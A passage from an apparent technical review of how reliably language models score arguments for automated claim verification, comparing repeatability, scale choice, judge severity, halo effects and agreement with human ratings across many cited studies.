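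A majority vote over the three runs brought the labels closer to human ones. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on consistent and inconsistent summaries, rose from 79.4% to 80.6% for Qwen3 and from 69.8% to 72.3% for the DeepSeek model. Haldar and Hockenmaier also warn that turning off random sampling hurts accuracy. The loss compared with a single sampled run was 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, no larger than the ordinary variation between runs, so a system that turns sampling off mainly loses the gain from voting.

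Longer scales leave more room for variation. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had twelve models rate chatbot answers from 1 to 5 and from 1 to 10. They drew ten ratings of each answer at a temperature of 0.7, the setting that ArgLLM uses. The most consistent models gave their most frequent score 70 to 80% of the time. A small Llama model with 8 billion parameters and Prometheus-v2 7B, a model trained specifically to judge text, did so only 40 to 50% of the time.

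Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, reports much steadier scores on a scale from 0 to 100. Two small models run locally, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each rated 300 chatbot answers three times. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen for 92.3%. Tiwari does not report the models' temperature, but they probably ran with very little randomness, since a Llama model of the same size varied so much at a temperature of 0.7. When LLaMA's scores did change, they changed a lot. The standard deviation averaged 0.277 points over all the answers, but about 10 points over just those whose scores changed, because the rest contributed 0.

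A temperature of 0 does not guarantee identical scores. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) tested this for *MÖVE*, their benchmark of language models for German public administration. Their judge, GPT-4o mini, is also the scorer in MArgE. It rated 200 items per task (summaries, answers to questions and lists of topics) ten times each, at temperature 0 and with a fixed random seed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores of a single item had an average standard deviation of 0.043 to 0.054, depending on the criterion. Dalerci and colleagues note that OpenAI does not guarantee identical outputs even with these settings. The mean over all 200 items was steadier, with 95% confidence intervals no wider than 0.021, but an argument graph uses the individual scores.

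In the fifth experiment, *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) audited essay grading, having registered the hypotheses and analysis before collecting any data. Twelve models from four providers rated 977 Brazilian practice essays for ENEM, the national school-leaving exam, and eleven of them rated 1,400 English essays. Each model rated each essay three times at a temperature of 0.7. Sunkavalli measured repeatability as the share of variance in a judge's scores that came from differences between essays rather than from repetition. Nine judges reached 0.80 with one rating per essay, and the other three needed the average of two. The nine include the newest models in the audit, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, both released in early 2026. Setting the temperature to 0 removed between 38% and 100% of the remaining variation, depending on the judge.

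Repeated ratings on ENEM's scale of 0 to 1,000 had a standard deviation of 43 points, or 0.043 of the scale. This is close to the figure for GPT-4o mini, though the tasks and settings were different. If argument scores also have a standard deviation of about 0.05, with normally distributed errors, then two arguments whose scores should differ by 0.15 will swap order less than 2% of the time. With a gap of 0.05, they will swap about 24% of the time. The two Kepler arguments would therefore usually keep their order in a second rating, but many closer pairs would not.

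### Steady scores that carry no information

A scorer that gives every argument 0.8 would get 100% on Tiwari's test of exact repeats, although it does not distinguish strong arguments from weak ones. Krippendorff's alpha is undefined for such a scorer because its ratings never differ within or between items, which makes the formula divide 0 by 0.

If every argument in a graph gets the same score, DF-QuAD in effect counts arguments. Suppose the claim's own score is 0.5 and every argument gets 0.8. Three supporters combine to 0.992 and two attackers to 0.96. The claim's final score is then 0.516, and it is judged true because the system wrote one more argument for it than against it.

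The two judges in Tiwari's experiment were largely consistent when they scored the same answer again, but their scores often differed from human ratings. Nine people also rated the 300 answers. LLaMA's scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the average human score, and Qwen's had 0.340. LLaMA was more consistent than Qwen but less accurate, scoring answers 23 points too high on average, compared with 9.5 points for Qwen. LLaMA's correlation with people was 0.59 for factual questions but 0.03 for mathematics. The two judges agreed with each other (0.531) more than either did with people, which suggests that they share some errors.

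These figures come from small judges scoring very weak answers, written by a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. The nine human raters also agreed unusually closely, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, whereas Haldar and Hockenmaier found an alpha of only 0.478 among people who judged the MT-Bench conversations. The gap between repeatability and accuracy may therefore be a different size for stronger models.

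The essay audit shows the same gap with better judges. Two trained human raters had scored each of its English essays, so Sunkavalli could compare a judge's typical error with the typical difference between the raters. When three ratings from the best judge were averaged, its error was smaller than that difference on one of the four sets of essays and larger on the other three. Taking more ratings made the average steadier but no closer to the human scores.

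### Where scores fall on the scale

*LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* describes ten short debates created for testing, with about ten arguments each. Qwen2.5 7B gave each argument a strength between 0 and 1. In a debate about a carbon tax, the seven arguments had an average strength of 0.83 with a standard deviation of 0.05. This standard deviation measures the spread between different arguments, not the repeatability of the scores. Across all ten debates, the average was 0.76 and the standard deviation 0.11, so the carbon-tax scores were more tightly bunched than usual.

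The individual scores show the problem more clearly than the average does. The model could give any score from 0 to 1, but it gave two of the seven arguments 0.9 and the other five 0.8, so 11 of the 21 possible pairs are tied. One of the arguments scored at 0.9 was the causal claim that "introducing a carbon tax reduces CO2 emissions". The other was that "we cannot ignore the immediate economic reality" for the people of Birmingham and beyond, which gives no checkable reason against the tax.

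Scores for chatbot answers bunch together in a similar way. Girrbach and colleagues used 5,000 prompts, each with one answer that GPT-4 had preferred and one that it had rejected. On a scale from 1 to 10, preferred answers often averaged above 8, but some of the strongest judges also gave rejected answers an average between 7 and 8. Each judge rated the answers one at a time, and most answers look good when there is nothing to compare them with. For five of the judges, the table shows the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer scored higher, the two answers tied, or the rejected answer scored higher.

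| Judge | Higher, 1–5 | Tied, 1–5 | Lower, 1–5 | Higher, 1–10 | Tied, 1–10 | Lower, 1–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 50.1 | 42.5 | 7.4 | 61.2 | 27.1 | 11.7 |
| Selene 70B | 50.0 | 43.8 | 6.2 | 56.4 | 34.0 | 9.6 |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 35.7 | 51.8 | 12.5 | 38.9 | 44.2 | 16.9 |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 16.9 | 69.0 | 14.1 | 34.3 | 33.8 | 31.9 |
| Prometheus-v2 7B | 20.6 | 60.3 | 19.1 | 34.6 | 30.7 | 34.7 |

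The longer scale reduced the number of ties, but it only helped if the judge could distinguish better answers from worse ones. For Llama 3 70B, the share of pairs in the right order rose by 11.1 percentage points and the share in the wrong order by 4.3. For InternLM2.5, the two shares rose by 17.4 and 17.8 points, so the longer scale separated tied answers about as well as chance. Asking for a percentage, as ArgLLM does, has the same limitation, because the difference between a score of 80 and one of 83 may be only noise.

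When a claim has one argument on each side and its own score is 0.5, a tie between the arguments' scores leaves the verdict to the system's rule for ties. If arguments for and against a claim tied as often as these answers did on the five-point scale, that rule would decide roughly half the verdicts, whatever the evidence. Bunching near the top of the scale is also a problem in larger graphs, where high scores quickly saturate DF-QuAD.

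### Using the model's internal probabilities

A language model chooses each word or number by assigning probabilities to the possible next ones. A printed score discards most of that information. Girrbach and colleagues propose to keep it by calculating a weighted average:

score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + … + 10 × p(10)

Here p(8), for example, is the probability that the model will print 8. Suppose a model rates two arguments and puts a 60% probability on 8 for each. For the first argument, it puts 30% on 7 and 10% on 9, and for the second, 10% on 7 and 30% on 9. Without sampling, it would print 8 for both, but the weighted averages are 7.8 and 8.2. Averaging makes exact ties rare, and it involves no random choice, so the same probabilities always give the same score.

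Across ten sets of answer pairs, using weighted scores instead of printed ones raised the average accuracy at picking the better answer from 0.74 to 0.80 for the model Phi-4, from 0.76 to 0.80 for Llama 3.3 70B and from 0.78 to 0.82 for Selene. The printed scores used the ten-point scale, with ties broken at random. Weighting made little difference to how well the scores matched ratings that people or GPT-4 had given to single answers. The average correlation was 0.59 for Phi-4 with either method and changed by only 0.01 for the other two models.

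It also fails for some models. Accuracy fell from 0.74 to 0.64 for Qwen3 14B, and Prometheus did not follow the new prompt. For such models, Girrbach and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations, using pairs of better and worse answers. With the classifier, accuracy was 0.78 for Qwen3 14B and 0.73 for Prometheus. They also tried asking whether an answer was good and using the probability of "yes" as the score. Those probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, which would make saturation worse under DF-QuAD.

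The debate framework described in *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* also draws on a model's probabilities, but in a different way. It uses the probability of the argument's own words, given the debate up to that point. The system averages the logarithms of these probabilities over the argument and rescales the results within each debate, so that the least expected argument gets 0 and the most expected gets 1. It then adjusts the prompted score:

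strength = prompted score × (1 + expectedness − average expectedness in the debate)

The system limits results to the range from 0 to 1. In the carbon-tax debate, the strengths now ranged from 0.40 to 1.00, and their standard deviation rose from 0.05 to 0.20. The strength of the remark about economic reality dropped from 0.9 to 0.40, which seems reasonable.

The wider spread is weak evidence that the scores are better, because the rescaling stretches the expectedness values from 0 to 1 in every debate, even when the arguments are equally good. Expected wording is also a doubtful sign of strength, since an original objection may be harder to predict than a cliché. Two arguments about spending the tax revenue on renewable energy rose from 0.8 to exactly 1.00, and under DF-QuAD either one would leave the other arguments on its side with no effect.

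### The choice of scale

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether the range of the scale affects how closely models' ratings agree with people's. Twelve graduate students and six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, covered tasks such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing and rating summaries.

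The measure was the intraclass correlation coefficient, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items. The rest comes from differences between raters and from unexplained error. In the version used here, a constant difference between raters lowers the coefficient. If people score three items at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and a model scores them at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the ordinary correlation is 1, but the intraclass correlation is 0.67. The intraclass correlation is therefore more relevant for larger argument graphs, where raising every score by the same amount can change the verdict.

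Agreement between the average human score and the average model score was highest on the 0–5 scale, at 0.853, compared with 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10. The lead of 0–5 over 0–100 is small for 150 items, and the best scale varied by benchmark. The 0–100 scale did best on the sentence-similarity benchmark, with 0.928 against 0.905, and the 0–10 scale did best on MT-Bench. On TruthfulQA, the source of the Kepler claim, the 0–5 scale led more clearly, with 0.565 against 0.476 for 0–100 and 0.404 for 0–10, but each benchmark contributed only 25 items.

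Li and colleagues compared the ranges of numbers given in the prompt. They allowed fractions on every scale, so a rater could give 4.15 out of 5 as easily as 83 out of 100, and their result is therefore not evidence for having fewer possible scores. They also rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1 and measured how consistent they were across the three scales, using all 5,497 items in the benchmarks. The average intraclass correlation was 0.958 for moral choices but 0.740 for MT-Bench, where Mistral 7B's was only 0.479. Part of that inconsistency is probably ordinary variation between runs, because the models ran at a temperature of 1 and gave their ratings on each scale separately.

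Pooling different tasks also made agreement look better than it was on the harder ones. On the 0–5 scale, the six models' average score had a reliability of 0.944 over all the items, but 0.632 on MT-Bench and 0.573 on summaries. The corresponding figures for the human panel were 0.899 and 0.930. Most of the variation in a set that mixes toxic and harmless remarks is easy to detect, which raises the pooled figure. A claim-verification system usually has to compare arguments about the same claim, and these may differ much less.

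### Severity, halo and changed models

The judges in Sunkavalli's essay audit differed most in severity. The most lenient, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores on the 1,000-point scale, and the harshest, Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below them. Yet all twelve judges' scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, because an ordinary correlation ignores constant differences. On the English essays, the most lenient and harshest judges were 15 to 33% of the scale apart, depending on the set, while the two trained human raters differed by about 1%.

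The audit also gives an estimate of how much of a judge's error would recur in a second rating. It divides the variance in the Brazilian scores as follows:

| Source of variance | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Essays and their set topics | 60.2% |
| Severity of the judge | 16.7% |
| Judge's particular reaction to an essay | 14.3% |
| Repetition | 7.8% |
| Judge's reaction to a set topic | 1.0% |

Having the same judge rate the essays again and averaging the results would reduce only the 7.8% of the variance that comes from repetition. Differences between judges account for 32.0%, so about four fifths of the variance that does not come from the essays would remain. A judge's severity would cancel out in a graph with one argument on each side and the claim's own score at 0.5, but its particular reaction to one argument would not. An error shared by all twelve judges would not appear in these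 differences, because the calculation compares the judges only with one another.

The MÖVE experiment supports the same conclusion. When GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3 rated the same 200 items for each criterion, their scores for an item had an average standard deviation of 0.100 to 0.221, two to four times that of repeated ratings by GPT-4o mini. Dalerci and colleagues found that the judges also ranked the items differently, so the disagreement was not only due to some judges being stricter overall. On faithfulness to the source, for example, GPT-4o mini rejected answers unless the source stated the connection explicitly, while Llama accepted reasonable inferences. Two scorers could likewise disagree about an argument because each consistently applies a different standard.

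Sunkavalli corrected for severity by subtracting each judge's average error, estimated from 100 human-scored essays. This reduced the judges' typical error from 191 points to 160. Most of the error remained, partly because severity can depend on the quality of the essay. On two of the four English sets, every judge was harsher on strong essays than on weak ones, which compresses the scale. Another set showed no such pattern, and the last showed the reverse. If judges scored arguments on a compressed scale, the arguments would stay in the same order, but weak ones would get too much weight relative to strong ones.

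A correction for one kind of text may not suit another. The judges in the audit were mostly harsh, whereas Tiwari's were generous to poor chatbot answers. Even with the same Brazilian essays, asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones changed the severity of some judges by more than half a standard deviation of the human scores. Severity in argument scoring would therefore have to be estimated from arguments rated with the prompt that the system uses.

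Halo is the tendency of one overall impression to influence several ratings that should be separate. The Brazilian exam has five criteria, including grammar and the quality of the argument, and a judge with a strong halo would score them all alike. Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that models had more halo than trained people, but the human figures came from different essays with different criteria. A later check used the same essays and criteria for both, and there the models had less halo. On one set of essays, the typical model had a halo of 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On another set, it had 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. Sunkavalli regards the question as open.

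Halo matters for systems such as ARGORA, which averages scores on three criteria. If one impression drives all three, the average contains little more information than a single score. In a test with six cheaper models, asking for each criterion in a separate prompt reduced the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16, but required five requests per essay instead of one.

A scorer can also change without any action by its users. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays, and the average score changed in all five. It rose by 45 points from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5, then fell by 133 from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6. It fell by 19 points between two versions of Opus and by 71 between two generations of Llama, and rose by 125 between two versions of Amazon's Nova Lite. Agreement with the human scores also changed in four of the five pairs, although the audit's registered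 prediction was that it would not.

A shift of 133 points is 0.133 of the scale, nearly the distance between neighbouring argument labels in MArgE. In the earlier example with one strong supporter and three middling attackers, raising each attacker by one label changed the verdict from true to false. Upgrading the scoring model could therefore reverse verdicts even if the claim, the arguments and the prompt stayed the same.

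Sonnet 4's provider restricted access to the model after it had rated the Brazilian essays but before it could rate the English ones, so the English half of the audit has eleven judges. Sunkavalli discovered the restriction through a fixed set of twelve essays that every model rated at intervals during the study. To detect shifts in severity, users can rescore a fixed set with the old and new versions and compare the averages. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but the 19-point change in Opus required about 100 essays.

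## Comparison with human ratings of arguments

Comparing a language model's scores with human ratings might expose consistent errors that rescoring the same arguments cannot, since people and language models should make at least some different mistakes. How much the comparison reveals depends on what people rated and how closely they agreed.

### Logic, rhetoric and dialectic

Researchers who collect such ratings often use a taxonomy that Henning Wachsmuth and colleagues published in 2017. It has three main dimensions, each with narrower parts:

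| Dimension | What annotators judge | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| Cogency (logic) | Whether the premises justify the conclusion | Premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient |
| Effectiveness (rhetoric) | Whether the argument persuades its audience | Credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriate language, arrangement |
| Reasonableness (dialectic) | Whether the argument helps to settle the dispute | The audience accepts its use, it brings agreement closer, and it rebuts enough counterarguments |

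With a rating for overall quality, this makes 15 ratings per argument.

ArgLLM's scoring prompt uses the word "compelling", which could refer to any of the three dimensions. Cogency is the most useful of these for a system that checks facts. An annotator would rate the argument that Kepler was born in 1571 high for acceptability and low for relevance, so separate ratings would show that the problem is its relevance.

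The invented royal decree against Kepler's books would be harder to catch. Under the experts' guidelines, a premise is acceptable if the annotator thinks it is true or sees no reason to doubt that it may be. A careful annotator who knew nothing about Spanish censorship could accept the decree and also rate the argument as relevant and sufficient. Some measures are designed to exclude truth. *Assessing the Minimal Dialectical Quality in Argumentation* (Rocha, Cozman and Villata, 2026) defines a standard that an essay meets if it supports its main points with cogent arguments and rebuts any objections it raises. The standard is independent of both persuasiveness and factual correctness so that software can apply it using only the text.

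### How closely people agree

*Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues, 2024) compares how experts, novices and language models rated 320 arguments from online debates. One topic was whether television is better than books, a question with no correct answer. Three experts had already rated every argument as low, medium or high on 15 dimensions of quality. For this study, 108 students with no background in the field each rated ten arguments, using simplified definitions.

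Krippendorff's alpha was 0.40 among the experts and 0.37 among the novices, about half the usual target of 0.8. Pooling the two groups lowered it to 0.25. The experts agreed most on reasonableness (0.45) and overall quality (0.44), and least on appropriate language and the rebuttal of counterarguments (both 0.17).

Even these agreement figures are probably too high. Wachsmuth's team chose the three experts from a pool of seven because they had agreed well in a pilot. Where an argument had more than three student ratings, Mirzakhmedova and colleagues kept the three that agreed best.

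Low agreement among human raters limits how well any model can appear to do. Suppose each expert's rating is the sum of a quality that all experts perceive and an independent error, and two experts' ratings correlate at 0.40. A model that measured the shared quality perfectly would correlate at only √0.40 ≈ 0.63 with one expert's ratings and 0.82 with the average of three experts' ratings. A model could exceed these limits if it shared the experts' errors, for example by giving the same undeserved credit to fluent prose.

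### Models that rate one argument at a time

The models in the comparison were GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, both long superseded. Each rated every argument at least three times on each dimension, with four versions of the prompt. Each model's ratings were far more consistent between runs than people's ratings were with one another. Alpha between runs was 0.73 to 0.78 for GPT-3.5 and 0.98 or more for PaLM 2, though PaLM 2's alpha fell to 0.76 to 0.78 when it also had to explain its ratings.

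Mirzakhmedova and colleagues compared the models with people only on arguments that all three experts, or all three novices, had rated the same. The experts were unanimous about the cogency of 122 arguments, for example. The table shows the models' agreement with the experts on the arguments they rated unanimously, as a range over the four prompts.

| Dimension | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cogency | −0.40 to −0.12 | 0.02 to 0.25 |
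| Acceptable premises | 0.02 to 0.49 | 0.47 to 0.59 |
| Relevant premises | 0.28 to 0.47 | 0.47 to 0.54 |
| Sufficient premises | −0.40 to −0.16 | 0.23 to 0.47 |
| Effectiveness | −0.24 to −0.17 | 0.09 to 0.29 |
| Reasonableness | −0.03 to 0.32 | 0.26 to 0.55 |
| Overall quality | −0.13 to 0.12 | 0.19 to 0.55 |

Both models were better at judging whether premises were acceptable or relevant than at judging overall cogency, the dimension a verifier most needs. A negative alpha means that ratings differ more than they would by chance. A constant gap can cause this even if the model does not rank the arguments in reverse, as when the experts rate most arguments low and the model rates most of them medium. GPT-3.5 did favour "medium" under two of the prompts.

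PaLM 2 also returned no rating in about 23% of cases, mostly because its content policy blocked arguments that discussed pornography or used offensive language. A verifier would need a rule for missing scores so that it doesn't treat them as low ones.

Mirzakhmedova and colleagues conclude that PaLM 2 could serve as an extra annotator, because adding five of its runs to the experts' ratings raised agreement (alpha) from 0.40 to 0.50. But the first added run lowered alpha to 0.37. The later gains would be expected even if PaLM 2 disagreed with the experts, because its runs give nearly the same ratings as one another.

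### Comparisons in pairs

People often find it easier to say which of two arguments is better than to rate each one, and a direct choice leaves no room for differences in severity. The Bradley-Terry model turns many such choices into a score for each argument. It gives every argument a positive strength γ and assumes that

probability that people prefer argument i to argument j = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

Software then finds the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. Suppose people choose argument A over B in four of six comparisons, and B over C in four of six. Strengths of 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C fit exactly, since 4/(4 + 2) and 2/(2 + 1) both equal 4/6. The model also predicts that people would prefer A to C 80% of the time, although nobody has compared those two.

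Multiplying all three strengths by ten would leave every prediction unchanged, so the scores are only relative. A, B and C could all be excellent or all be worthless with the same scores. A verifier using such scores would need another rule to convert them to base scores between 0 and 1.

Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, applied the model to 1,271 arguments on 20 debate topics. Crowdworkers had made 13,952 comparisons for each of the three main dimensions, or about 22 per argument. Twelve open models, with 7 billion to 104 billion parameters, judged the same pairs by answering "A", "B" or "Tie". Each model judged every pair three times, and the majority answer counted. Ocampo and colleagues counted each tie as one win for both arguments, then compared the resulting scores with those from the human choices.

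Llama 3.3 70B did best when its prompt included three worked examples. Its scores correlated with the human scores at 0.473 (Pearson), 0.477 (Spearman) and 0.327 (Kendall). The Kendall correlation is the share of pairs of arguments that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, 0.327 means that about 66% of pairs are in the same order, compared with 50% for a random ranking. Several weaker models had correlations close to zero or slightly negative.

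The individual choices look less impressive. Llama gave the same answer as the crowdworker for 52.9% of pairs, but answering "A" every time would have matched 46.9%. Ocampo and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.493, which they call moderate. Kappa is meant to correct for chance, and under the usual formula a judge that always answers "A" gets 0. Ocampo and colleagues report between 0.41 and 0.44 for that judge, so their figures are not on the usual scale. If Llama used the three answers in the same proportions as the crowdworkers, 52.9% agreement would give an ordinary kappa of about 0.22. The rankings are better than this suggests because each argument's score combines many choices, and some of the errors cancel.

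The paper describes the models as stable, with fewer than 7.75% of cases changing between runs. That percentage comes from the least stable setup, which used Mistral 22B, and is the share of pairs for which the three runs gave three different answers. All three runs of that setup agreed on only 35% of pairs. Most setups were much steadier, and many gave the same answer on every run for each of the 13,952 pairs. One of these, based on Mistral 7B, matched the crowdworkers on 22% of pairs, which is worse than the 36% that random answers matched.

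Only one crowdworker judged each pair, so the rate of agreement between people is unknown, and a correlation of 0.47 could be close to the limit set by human disagreement or far below it. The results are almost identical across the three dimensions, with Llama's Pearson correlation at 0.474 for logic, 0.476 for rhetoric and 0.469 for dialectic. The dimensions may be equally hard to judge, but the same pattern would appear if people's and models' ratings on all three reflected a single general impression.

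### Position in a debate

An argument's strength depends partly on the arguments around it. Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, tested whether models' rankings reflect this. They gave four models the text of a debate, without marking which arguments attacked or supported which, and had them rank the arguments by strength. The reference ranking came from QuAD, the predecessor of DF-QuAD, rather than from people.

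On 19 debates from the website DebatePedia, the average Spearman correlation with the QuAD ranking rose from 0.11 with a plain prompt to 0.46 with a prompt that included three worked examples with step-by-step reasoning. On the three acts of the play *Twelve Angry Men*, some of which have many more arguments than the debates, it rose from 0.11 to only 0.35. The models also relied on the order of the conversation. When Sanayei and colleagues shuffled the arguments but kept the links between them, the correlation for Llama 3 70B with the best prompt fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on DebatePedia and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play.

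Every argument in the reference calculation had a base score of 0.5, so these results do not show whether a model can tell a good argument from a bad one. An argument with no replies stayed at 0.5, one with a single unanswered attacker fell to 0.25, and one with a single unanswered supporter rose to 0.75. A false statement with no replies would therefore rank above a sound one with a single unanswered attacker.

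In ArgLLM, the formula already accounts for the links between arguments, so the scorer should rate each argument as if nobody had replied to it. If the scorer lowered a rating because of a good objection, and the graph also contained that objection, it would be counted twice.

### Errors of fact

Claim verification depends on whether premises are true, and people should agree about this more than about persuasiveness. Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ReviewScore* using peer reviews of machine-learning papers, where an annotator can check a criticism against the paper. Fifteen graduate students spent 244 hours annotating 657 points from reviews of 40 papers. They found that 15.2% of the criticisms were wrong or rested on a false premise, and that the papers already answered 26.4% of the reviewers' questions.

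Agreement was only a little better than for argument quality. The median alpha across the five groups of student annotators was 0.489, after they had rechecked the points on which they disagreed. Some of the disagreement arose because one criticism can contain several premises, some true and some false, which annotators weigh differently.

Eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, rated the same points from 1 to 5. Their weighted kappa with the human labels, which penalises large differences more than small ones, was between 0.26 and 0.38. F1 balances the share of a model's flags that are right against the share of faulty points it finds. The models' F1 scores for detecting faulty points were between 0.38 and 0.48, while flagging every point would have scored about 0.30.

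The models did worst on criticisms that came without reasons, where no model had an F1 above 0.24 and two scored 0. Some of these criticisms expressed values that nobody could check. But ArgLLM's supporting argument that Kepler's works were once controversial also comes without reasons, and the scorer has no paper to check it against.

Ryu and colleagues also broke each reasoned criticism into premises, including unstated ones, and had models rate each premise separately. A criticism counted as faulty if any premise was false. With this method, F1 rose from 0.137 to 0.466 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.218 to 0.481 for GPT-5. However, the human labels were redefined in the same way, so the F1 scores for the two methods were measured against different labels. F1 also tends to rise when faulty items are more common. Still, Gemini's kappa was 0.386 for individual premises and 0.124 for whole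 criticisms, which is some evidence that narrower questions are easier to answer consistently.

A clear definition may matter as much as a narrow question. *PremiseCheck* (2026) reports that earlier sets of annotated reviews label factual errors inconsistently or not at all, and it applies a single definition to reviews from three fields. For one of its sources, GPT-5.5 sorted errors that experts had already found into factual and other kinds. Two of the project's authors independently checked 178 comments and agreed with the model's labels, with kappas of 0.76 and 0.77. This agreement is much higher than in *ReviewScore*, but sorting known errors is easier than finding them.

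Researchers who plant errors in papers don't need human ratings, because they already know what is wrong. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) inserted 145 errors into 55 conference papers and had two open models review them. The models found 12.1% of the errors, or 22.2% when the prompt included a sentence telling them to verify the content. Giving the models the papers' figures as well as the text raised their review scores but lowered the number of errors they found, so a score can improve even when the checking gets worse.

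### Research proposals

People disagree even more about research proposals, which nobody can check against a source. The wording of the prompt also strongly affects how well a model matches their judgments. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B, which was also the most lenient judge in Sunkavalli's essay audit, recognised all the proposals that experts had judged sound but only 5.4% of those they had judged weak. With a stricter prompt, it recognised 74.4% of the sound proposals and 55.6% of the weak ones.

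*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) largely avoided the problem of severity by comparing proposals in pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 AI safety research proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four people scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53% of the time, close to chance. Discussion alone did not improve agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement was 68% among preferences in which the researcher reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only confident preferences with a gap of at least two points between the scores, and limited how often any proposal could appear. They estimate human accuracy at 77% on the remaining 92 pairs. A stricter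 method, which uses only the 50 pairs that another researcher had scored in full, gives 83%.

When comparing pairs of proposals, the best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the one researchers preferred 60% of the time. The other models scored as low as about 41%. Fable 5 reached 58% when it scored each proposal separately, which is closer to how ArgLLM and MArgE score arguments. Both of its results required maximum reasoning effort. At low effort, it scored 48% on pairs and 46% on single proposals.

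With 92 pairs, a model that guessed at random would score between about 40% and 60% 95% of the time, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, so progress in other areas has evidently not carried over to this task.

One cause of the models' mistakes is that they often judged how well a proposal answered its question, such as how to improve tests of a model's security. Both the models and the researchers had instructions not to focus on this. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a question. On those 18 pairs, models improved by 17 percentage points when the question was removed from the prompt.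 ArgLLM's scorer always sees the statement that an argument supports or attacks, so it might likewise reward an argument for addressing the statement directly, regardless of the argument's quality.

The human ratings have weaknesses too. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. The 77% figure also applies only to pairs selected for clear preferences. On typical pairs, there may be little human agreement for a model to match.

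### Human ratings as the standard

Experts, novices and safety researchers all disagreed widely about individual arguments, as Freedman and colleagues expected. Comparing model scores with human ratings still has value. When three experts independently give an argument the same rating for cogency and GPT-3.5 tends to give a different one, subjectivity doesn't explain the difference well. People also agree more when they judge narrower questions or only the cases they are sure about, so researchers can choose which ratings are worth matching.

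The stronger objection is that people can rate an argument highly even when it is weak evidence. A score should get a large weight only if it has a high likelihood ratio, which the definition of persuasiveness does not guarantee.

Agreement with human ratings of persuasiveness is not sufficient for accurate verdicts. If the model that writes the arguments is equally persuasive on both sides of every claim, even scores that match those ratings exactly provide no information about which side is right, and the verdicts will be right half the time.

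Scores also don't have to agree with human ratings to be useful as weights. Suppose another scorer ignores persuasiveness and only checks whether the fact cited in each argument is real, giving 0.8 if it is and 0.2 if it isn't. Its scores might not correlate with the human ratings. Suppose also that the cited fact is real in 80% of arguments on the correct side and 40% of those on the wrong side, independently of each other. With one argument on each side and the claim's own score at 0.5, the correct side would score higher for 48% of claims and lower for 8%. The remaining 44% would be ties, which ArgLLM labels false. If half the claims are true, half of those labels would be right, and the system would reach the correct verdict 70% of the time.

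## Tests that change an argument's style, author or wording

People disagree so much about individual arguments that their ratings can't confirm many of a scorer's faults. Another kind of test needs no human ratings. The experimenter changes one feature of a text that should not affect the argument's strength, such as its length or stated author, and has the same model score both versions. The average difference in score over many texts measures the effect of that change.

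These tests only work if the edit changes nothing else, and rewriting can make a text worse. In *Argument Collapse* (2026), a model of writing preferences compared debate claims by language models with claims by people. It chose neither group significantly more often when the human claims were in their original wording. When the human claims were paraphrased, it chose the language models' claims 64% of the time, probably because paraphrasing had made the human ones slightly worse. Some features that look superficial are also real evidence. For example, a source's past accuracy is a good reason to trust it, so a scorer is not biased for taking that record into account.

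### Web evidence in 2024

In an early study of this kind, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected passages from real web pages on both sides of contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. A model saw one "yes" passage and one "no" passage and had to answer from those texts alone. The study paired each passage with at least five opposing passages, in both orders, and defined its win rate as the share of trials in which the model gave that passage's answer.

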